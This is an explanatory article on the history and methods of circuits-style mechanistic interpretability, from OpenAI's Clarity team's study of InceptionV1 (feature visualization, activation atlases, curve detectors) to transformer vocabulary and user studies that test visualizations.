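# OpenAI's Clarity Team and the Circuits Line of Interpretability Research

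## What is inside a neural network, and what interpreting one means

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute and how they affect one another. Much of its vocabulary comes from OpenAI's Clarity team, a small group led by Chris Olah that studied a single image classifier, neuron by neuron, from about 2018 to 2021. Olah and several colleagues later applied the approach to language models at the AI company Anthropic, and other laboratories, start-ups, universities and independent researchers have since adopted it.

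Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings. Programmers choose the network's overall shape and its data, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. Anyone who has the file can look at the numbers, but working out what they do is harder. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their systems acquire.

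### Neurons, weights and directions

A neuron is a small calculation that yields one number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each takes the activations of the previous layer as input (the first layer takes raw data, such as the brightness of pixels). Every connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that stays fixed once training ends. To find a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The image networks in the early work used ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

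In a simple example, neurons A and B sit in one layer and both feed neuron C in the next. A has a high activation (researchers say it "fires") where an image contains a curve bending upward, and B where the curve bends downward. The weight from A to C is 2, the weight from B to C is −1, and C's bias is −1. On one image A has activation 3 and B has 1, so C's total is 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, and ReLU leaves it at 4. On another image A has 1 and B has 4, so the total is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, and ReLU sets C's activation to 0. A positive weight excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. Here, that makes C a more selective detector of upward curves than A, which still fired weakly on the second image. Without ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

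Training sets all these numbers by gradient descent. The procedure computes the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes with each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

The activations of A and B on the first image, (3, 1), are the coordinates of a point on a plane. A layer with 480 neurons gives a point in a space of 480 dimensions, which is harder to picture, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction in that space is a linear combination of the layer's neurons, in which each neuron's activation is multiplied by a coefficient and the results are added. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 = 2.6 on the first image. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, which is A's activation, so a single neuron is the simplest case of a direction. C's weights, (2, −1), are also a direction. C computes how far the previous layer's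 activations extend along that direction, then applies its bias and the ReLU.

Directions have weights between them, just as neurons do. Moving the earlier layer's activations one unit along (0.6, 0.8) raises C's total by 0.6×2 − 0.8×1 = 0.4, so 0.4 is the weight from that direction to C. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identifies features, the properties of the input that a network represents, with directions. It can therefore define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In practice the early circuits researchers mostly studied single neurons, since many of these seemed to have a recognizable meaning. Others did not, such as one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

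### Convolutions and InceptionV1

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If every neuron had a separate weight for each of them, the network would have to learn what a curve looks like separately for every place a curve might appear. A convolution avoids this by sliding a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, over the picture and applying the same weights at each position. The output is a map, called a channel, of how strongly the pattern is present at each place. Later layers do the same to the maps of earlier layers. A positive weight in the top left of the grid then means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires toward the top left of the patch the grid covers. A person can view the whole grid as a small picture of where the earlier neuron's firing excites the later one.

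Circuits researchers count a whole channel as one neuron, because every position in it shares the same weights. The first layer of the network they studied produces 112 × 112 × 64 activations for each image, about 800,000, but counted this way it has only 64 neurons to interpret.

That network was InceptionV1, which its makers called GoogLeNet. It won the classification part of the 2014 ImageNet competition, for which entrants trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, *Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture and left the right category out of its top five guesses 6.67% of the time. A single network with one crop, which is closer to what the circuits researchers studied, had a top-five error of 10.07%. The categories include about a hundred kinds of dog,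 some as hard to tell apart as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which partly explains why so many of the network's neurons relate to dogs.

InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. It starts with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions side by side with a pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood, and stacks the results. Module 3b, for instance, outputs 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 channels. The circuits literature refers to these modules by names such as "mixed3b", and "4b:409" means neuron 409 of module 4b. The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list add up to roughly 7 million weights, which is few by present standards.

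InceptionV1's 1×1 convolutions make those weights harder to interpret. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position, and InceptionV1 uses it to cut the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters, which require more computation. Neurons in adjacent modules are therefore often connected through a narrow intermediate layer. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of this layer to get one grid per pair of neurons. They acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU in between, so the weights pictured in their articles slightly simplify what the network computes.

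### The parts of a transformer

Language models have a different architecture, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the account of transformers that later interpretability work relies on. Anthropic began its study of language models with this paper. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

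From there on, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers come in pairs. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For the current token, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector at the current position and each earlier one, then converts the matches into shares that sum to one. For the word "she", a head might give the largest share to a woman's name three words back. The head then multiplies the "value" vector at each of those positions by its share, sums the results, and adds a transformed version of the total to the current position's stream.

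The other half of the pair is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. It works on each position separately and consists of ordinary neurons like A, B and C. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. After the final pair, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

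A ReLU layer applies its function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something. The residual stream gives no such reason. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore has to look for directions in that space rather than at its individual numbers.

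### Explaining an output and reverse engineering a network

People have meant different things by "interpreting" a network. Someone with a rejected loan application or a doubtful diagnosis wants to know why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with the question behind mechanistic interpretability, which is how the model solves a whole class of problems.

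The standard tool for explaining a single output of an image classifier is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the easy case of a linear model, where the score for a class is $S(I) = w^T I + b$: a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels,

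$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map shows the largest absolute value across the three colors at each pixel as brightness. Computing it requires one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. Since a map may light up only part of an object, they took its brightest and darkest areas as samples of object and background, and a separate color-based segmentation program filled in the rest. This procedure had a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on category labels, without marked object positions.

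Other researchers produced many variants of saliency maps, often judging them by whether the pictures looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this standard was unreliable. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, which should greatly change any map that explains what the network learned. Plain gradients changed, and so did GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, showed no change, and neither did its combination with GradCAM. With integrated gradients, also a popular method, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the signed values lost their correlation with the originals almost at once. The researchers also trained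 networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

These failures count against particular methods, and plain gradients passed both tests. But even a sound saliency map has a deeper limit. It holds for one image and shows where the score is sensitive, but not how the network uses what is there. A bright patch over a dog's head fits a network that recognizes heads and one that recognizes fur texture equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also objects that a map can reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism.

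Olah's method for reverse engineering a neural network was to understand the neurons correctly and then the weights that connect them. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he compares a network no one has interpreted yet to a program whose variables have all lost their definitions. The weights are the program's instructions, and they make no sense until one knows what the variables stand for. That is why people had long looked at weights in the earliest layer, where the inputs are pixels and need no interpretation, but rarely in later layers. Elhage and colleagues later compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled file.

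Explanations of this kind make predictions that an experiment can disprove. If a neuron detects animal heads turned to the right, deleting it should worsen the network's performance on animals facing right, and Olah reported this result. But he estimated that the team understood only about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", and added that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. Olah and colleagues conceded that a statement about a circuit covers much less than a statement about the model's overall behavior, and hoped that enough of these small statements would eventually add up to a broader understanding.

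Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to this contrast. Olah coined it to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods when interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency. They also show that the line has blurred. Language researchers had studied the insides of their models for years before the name existed, so in their field the break was more social than technical, and people who call their work mechanistic now use gradient-based attribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the field broadly, as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior, and include work on neural networks from the 1980s in its history. The Clarity team tried to meet the older, narrower standard of explaining a computation through features and the weights between them.

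### The people, from Google to Anthropic and beyond

Olah began this work at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, where he and colleagues published their main article on visualizing neurons in 2017. Around 2018 he moved to OpenAI, and that year he began trying to explain neurons by their weights. Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov worked with him there as the Clarity team, which published its circuits articles from March 2020 to April 2021. Around the end of 2020, Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic, where they began applying the approach to language models in 2021. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made it central to the company's direction. Neel Nanda, an author of Anthropic's December 2021 paper, was at Google DeepMind by January 2025. By then Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who had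 informally advised Olah's team in 2020, was at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

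## Feature visualization and activation atlases, 2015–2019

Olah planned to understand the neurons before the weights, so he needed a way to find out what a neuron deep in the network responds to. Feature visualization does this by keeping the trained weights fixed and adjusting an image step by step until the chosen neuron fires strongly.

### From activation maximization to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the technique under the name activation maximization. Let $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and biases and $x$ for the input image. They looked for

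$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

the image that gives the largest activation among all images whose pixel values, taken as a vector, have length $\rho$. Without that limit, more extreme pixel values could raise the activation forever. For a first-layer neuron the answer is proportional to the neuron's own weights. For deeper neurons no formula exists, so they used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels, computed how the activation changes with each pixel, moved all the pixels a little in the direction that raised it, rescaled the image to length $\rho$, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising.

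Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs. They ran each third-layer unit from nine random starts and expected scattered results, since such a function can have many separate peaks, but most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, they found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from.

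Six years later, three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), applied the idea to networks trained on photographs. In *Inceptionism*, a blog post from Olah's time as an intern, they started from noise and adjusted it toward a category such as "banana". This worked badly until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlated neighboring pixels. The visualizations could reveal faults in what a network had learned. The images for "dumbbell" came out with a weightlifter's arm attached, and the engineers guessed that the training set contained no dumbbell without an arm holding it.

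They also tried starting from a photograph and, instead of targeting a category, strengthening whatever activations the photograph already caused across a whole layer. If part of a cloud slightly activated bird-related neurons, each step made it look more like a bird and raised those activations further, until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers produced strokes and ornament. The technique, which became known as DeepDream, gives a rough idea of how abstract a layer's features are, but it does not isolate any single neuron.

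In the same month, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced two tools. One made optimized images for features at every layer, using several new constraints because earlier images had been hard to recognize. The other displayed a network's activations live as the user moved in front of a webcam.

### The 2017 algorithm

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, compared the available techniques, added new ones, and gave the method its usual form. It appeared in Distill, an online journal for interactive articles, and used GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

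The user first decides what to maximize. This can be one neuron at one position in the image or a channel at every position, which the team used for most of its pictures. DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer. For an output category, the user can maximize either the logit or the probability computed from it. The probability of "banana" rises when its logit rises, but also when the logits of the other 999 categories fall, and an image that only lowers the other logits may look nothing like a banana. Logits gave better pictures, though the team also considered that probabilities might just be harder to optimize.

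Plain gradient ascent on any of these objectives gives an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong after changes a person would hardly notice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to understand the patterns fully, but they traced a good part of them to layers that skip positions. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. This unevenness produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each step of the ascent adds more of it to the image. Pooling has a similar effect.

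Some methods reduce noise by penalizing high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. They can subtract the total difference between neighboring pixels from the objective or blur the image after every step. But edges are rapid changes too, so both techniques also weaken them.

Random transformation shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each optimization step, so only patterns that still excite the neuron after such changes keep growing. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the filters loses its effect when it moves a few pixels, but a picture of an eye still excites the neuron. The published recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8, and crops the padding.

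A stronger constraint is to train another network to generate realistic images and search only among its outputs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did this in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* and got images that look almost real. *Feature Visualization* argues that nobody can then tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. The team therefore relied on random transformations and on a change to how the program stores the image, which it considered its main technical contribution.

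Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change with every pixel. The program can store the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. In natural photographs the broad waves are much stronger, so it gives each wave $k$ a scale $s_k$, large for broad waves and small for fine ones, and stores a number $z_k$ such that the wave's actual strength is $c_k = s_k z_k$. Gradient ascent now acts on $z_k$. With step size $\eta$, the change in the image is

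$$\Delta c_k = s_k\,\Delta z_k = s_k \cdot \eta\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_k} = \eta\, s_k^2\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial c_k}.$$

A wave with a tenth of the scale therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. In practice the factor is closer to ten, because the team used the Adam optimizer, which evens out gradient sizes. Blurring removes fine detail whether or not the neuron responds to it, while this method lets fine detail form, but only if the gradient consistently favors it. Because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, the team similarly measured their correlation in the training set and optimized in three uncorrelated color channels.

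A typical image took 2,560 optimization steps. It remained unclear whether the new way of storing images only sped up the search or also steered it toward different images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept producing better images as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But the new storage also reduced noise when every other constraint was switched off, which suggests that it steered the search as well.

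### Optimized images and dataset examples

A simpler way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimization because photographs don't separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two activates the neuron. An optimized image need not include the face if the eyes are enough.

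But an optimized image usually shows only one strong example, and a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing. The team therefore had the program make several images at once and rewarded it for making them different. For each image it computes a table, the Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j].$$

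An entry is large where the two channels fire at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which textures and shapes occur together and ignores where they are. Moving an object to another corner does not count as a difference. To compare the images, the program writes each table out as one long list of numbers and scales the list to length 1, which gives a vector $g_a$ for image $a$. The product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is then the cosine similarity of two tables, and it is close to 1 when they are nearly alike. The diversity term adds up these products for all pairs of images and reverses the sign,

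$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b,$$

and the program maximizes it together with the neuron's activation.

For neuron 143 of module 4a, simple optimization produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess for what the neuron detects. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The term can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, just to make the images differ. For one neuron it brought out cats, foxes and cars, which no single description covers.

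Mixtures like this made the team doubt that single neurons were the right units. They also optimized images for random directions, which often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, a problem that occupied later researchers for years. They also published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet. In Google's 2017 announcement of the article, the team described a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

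### Building Blocks: adding attribution

Feature visualization shows what excites a neuron, but not whether that neuron mattered for a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues, combined it with attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

When a photograph passes through the network, each layer produces a block of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for channel. A person can't interpret a statement such as "channel 409 has activation 12 here," so the team replaced each channel's number with that channel's feature visualization and sorted the pictures by strength of activation. They called the result a semantic dictionary. At one position on a photograph of a Labrador, the strongest entries may look like a floppy ear or a dog's snout. The team preferred pictures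 to written labels because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors for ears of different droopiness and length, and a single label would hide those differences.

To attribute an output to individual neurons, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If a neuron has activation 3, and raising it by one unit would raise the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.5, its contribution is 1.5. Because this method assigns importance to intermediate features, rather than to pixels as a saliency map does, a user can ask whether a floppy ear detected at one position contributed to "Labrador retriever", and which features in the previous layer contributed to the floppy ear.

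A layer has tens of thousands of such numbers for each photograph. The team added them up by position, which hides the channels, or by channel, which hides the positions. They also used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the whole table with a handful of groups, each combining some channels with some positions. This worked well as a summary, but each new photograph requires new groups.

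Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues discussed doubts about their tools in a section of the article. Many neurons seemed to keep the same meaning across images, but some did not. Attribution was also uncertain, because neurons can interact. Suppose an output equals the product of two neurons' activations. If both start at zero and one rises first, the output stays at zero until the other rises too, so the credit each neuron gets depends on the order. Multiplying activation by gradient credits each neuron with the whole output. The team considered attribution well grounded only between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear. Between more distant layers, they expected interactions to matter less than critics feared. The later circuits articles mostly kept to adjacent layers, where researchers can inspect the weights directly.

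They also suggested training a network on people's feedback about its internal features, so that it would make the right decisions for the right reasons. They warned that such training could instead produce a network that only looks right in the interface.

### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph, and a catalog of neurons shows them one at a time, although neurons fire in combinations. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Ian Johnson and Olah, maps the combinations that occur in practice. It compares individual neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than its words do. Carter (2019) announced the article on Google's research blog as joint work with colleagues at OpenAI, where Olah worked by then.

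To make an atlas, they ran a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. This gave a million vectors, each with several hundred numbers. An algorithm called UMAP then arranged the vectors on a flat map, so that similar ones mostly ended up close together. The team laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally it ran feature visualization in reverse order, so to speak, by optimizing an image for each average vector $v$. The objective was

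$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}},$$

where $h$ is the activation vector that the image produces. This equals the ordinary product $h \cdot v$ multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A larger $n$ rewards matching the direction of $v$ over simply producing large activations. The team found that this helped but could not fully explain why. Each cell also got a label, the category whose logit its activations raised most on average.

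In the atlas of module 4c, animal heads lie in one corner. Fur and backs lie below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and open water. People, printed text and fruit have their own regions. Sand and water are still separate in module 4c, and both count strongly toward the class "sandbar", while a single cell in the atlas of module 5b combines them.

The team also filtered the atlases by category and compared pairs of categories that the network might confuse. For "scuba diver" against "snorkel", one cell on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network apparently used its locomotive features to recognize air tanks. For "great white shark" against "grey whale", one cell seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When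 the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top category changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at changing the category to "wok". The researchers had expected this because the noodle cells lay near the middle of the comparison.

For a broader test, the researchers made ten patches for each comparison and pasted them onto 1,000 training photographs of the original category, with a patch of random noise as a control. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about 2 of 5 photographs, or 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size. Patches that a program optimizes to fool a classifier work far more reliably. The baseball result matters because a person correctly predicted a strange error from a picture of the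 network's activations. But the team chose the comparisons and reported that others yielded no such patches, so the test supports the interpretation of certain cells far better than the atlas as a whole.

Carter and colleagues listed other weaknesses. An atlas shows only activations that the sampled photographs cause, and flattening hundreds of dimensions into two breaks many of the connections between regions. The atlas's appearance also depends on the layout algorithm's settings and the grid size. Similar features appear in unrelated places in different atlases, which makes it hard to compare two layers or two versions of a network.

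### Lucid

Most of this work ran on Lucid, a library that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote from Mordvintsev's earlier code. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced its release on Google's open-source blog, along with notebooks that ran in a browser without any installation. Lucid has separate modules for the algorithm's objectives, ways of storing an image, random transformations and optimization. The tutorial describes it as a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream. Version 0.3 let users run the same commands on 27 vision models and check whether something found in InceptionV1 also appeared in the others.

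Volunteers maintained the library. According to its documentation, it was research code and did not support TensorFlow 2, the second version of the Google framework it depended on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project as archived and last changed in February 2023.

### Do the images help people predict a neuron?

All of these methods rest on feature visualization, and from the start some researchers suspected that the pictures were misleading. The constraints that remove noise also shape the picture, and a neuron's maximum is a poor guide to its behavior at ordinary levels. Authors might also publish only the neurons that look good. Researchers in Tübingen tested whether the pictures were misleading, using the 2017 method and InceptionV1.

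Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that did the opposite. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Guessing gives 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Results were slightly but not significantly better for channels the researchers had picked as interpretable than for random ones, which weakens the charge of cherry-picking.

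The first experiment had only ten participants, though a second with 23 repeated the main finding. Both used photographs from the extremes of a channel's activation range, which is the easiest case. One could also object that photographs naturally help people judge other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that users mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer for those users, but it leaves open whether feature visualization has the advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed, since a person can match photographs by a shared background without knowing what the neuron responds to.

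A year later, the same group tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each of two copies. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dog eyes should pick the copy with the eyes uncovered. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and the two lead authors did all the trials.

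With no reference images, participants scored 60%, above chance because they could guess that the more conspicuous part of a photograph mattered. They scored about 68% with optimized images, and 66% or 67% with real photographs, photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images. If optimization isolated the cause of a neuron's firing in a form that people can use, its advantage should have been clearest on this task, but the experiment detected no advantage over the other reference images. The lead authors, who knew the task well, showed the same pattern as the crowd workers.

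Participants in both experiments had only the pictures as evidence. A researcher studying a circuit also has the neuron's weights and can spend days on it, and neither experiment measured how much the pictures help in that setting. But an average gain of eight points over no pictures is too small for an optimized image to establish what a neuron does. The image can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then need to check against other evidence, such as photographs or the neuron's connections to the previous layer.

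## The OpenAI Clarity team and its three claims about circuits, 2018–2020

At OpenAI, Olah's group used feature visualization as evidence alongside photographs, artificial test images and the weights themselves. It explained the approach in *Zoom In*, an essay published in Distill on March 10, 2020 as the first in a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. Olah and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior. They proposed instead to examine single neurons, and even single weights, much as a biologist examines cells, and to spend thousands of hours on it if necessary. On the thread's page in Distill, they explain that they chose InceptionV1 because its neurons, though numerous at about 10,000, are few enough for a group to study one at a time. They also warn readers there to treat the articles as "early stage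 exploratory research".

### Who did what

The essay lists Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as authors. According to its author notes, Olah began the work and built several of the tools for it, and Goh extended it and worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons. Goh also found the first recurring pattern in the weights, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. Cammarata then took on much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain in terms of their weights, and studied curve detectors in detail. He also brought in ideas from systems biology, which studies how the parts of a living thing work together as a network. Two acquaintances of the team, Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry, had introduced him to that field's "circuit motifs", patterns that recur in many biological networks.

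Schubert analyzed the high-low frequency detectors, a less obvious family of neurons. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software infrastructure. Olah wrote most of the essay and advised everyone throughout. Cammarata helped develop its framing and revised the final text. The essay gives Carter's affiliation as OpenAI, but in his 2020 talk Olah listed him among "friends at other orgs" rather than as part of the Clarity team.

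Others took part through a public chat channel. By the time of the talk, the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and roughly ten researchers at several institutions were working on circuits projects.

Before the essay came out, Olah presented its ideas in a keynote at the 2019 VISxAI workshop on visualization and AI, and informally at the Canadian institutes MILA and Vector and at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. Neuroscientists influenced the methods. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the input, such as its angle, changes. He also urged them to study neurons in families. They used both ideas in their case for curve detectors.

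### Three claims in the manner of Schwann

In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann proposed one of the first theories close to modern cell theory. He claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues took this as a reason to state strong versions of their beliefs even at the risk of being wrong, and they called their own three claims speculative.

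Their first claim is that features, understood as directions, are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that researchers can also study and understand circuits rigorously. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues meant all three as factual statements about networks and as advice on how to study them. They acknowledged that others had suggested versions of the first and third.

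The first claim relies on the term "meaningful". The essay's glossary defines a meaningful feature as one that genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person can state, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, even if it does so noisily. Some researchers thought it almost obvious that neurons met this standard, while others believed that earlier reports of such neurons were mistakes. Olah and colleagues thought part of the problem was vocabulary, since people had no clear way to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

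### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

The team's main test case was a family of curve-detecting neurons in module mixed3b. The family falls between features that nearly everyone accepted, such as edge detectors, and ones that many doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. Each neuron responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels at one particular orientation, and responds more when the two sides of the curve differ in color. Lines perpendicular to the curve also excite it slightly. The team excluded from the family neurons that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle, spiral or S-shape.

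The first argument comes from feature visualization. Images optimized for these neurons reliably show curves. Everything in such an image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so this shows that curves cause the firing. Other things may also make the neurons fire, since optimization may find only one cause.

The second argument comes from ImageNet photographs. The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. The moderate cases matter because a neuron may respond to one thing at full strength and to something else at ordinary levels. The Tübingen experiments on feature visualization used photographs from the extremes, so they did not test for this.

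Photographs contain many things besides curves, so for the third argument the team generated images, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near their expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. For the fourth, the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron. That neuron's activation gradually faded as the neuron for the next orientation began to fire, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees. This is hard to explain if each neuron responds to some other property that accompanies curves.

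The remaining three arguments concern weights. First, the weights from earlier neurons into a curve detector can be read as a procedure for finding curves. The team saw no sign of a second procedure among them, although it could not explain many of the smaller weights. Second, curve detectors connect to later neurons for which curves are useful, such as those for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and these neurons use the curve detectors as expected. Third, the team replaced the trained weights with ones it set by hand, using only its understanding of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the original. In Olah's account, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

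The handmade version is the most demanding of the seven, because a vague or incomplete explanation would not produce a working detector. But it shows only that the explanation is enough to detect curves, and the trained neurons could still do something else as well. Olah and colleagues accepted this and concluded that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect. They thought their evidence met the standards of neuroscience, which, unlike machine learning, had a long tradition of judging claims of this kind.

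With some adjustments, the team also applied all seven arguments about curve detectors to high-low frequency detectors. These neurons fire where one side has fine, rapidly changing detail and the other is smooth, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had predicted such a feature. That makes it a better test than curves, since researchers who expect to find curve detectors may be too quick to see them.

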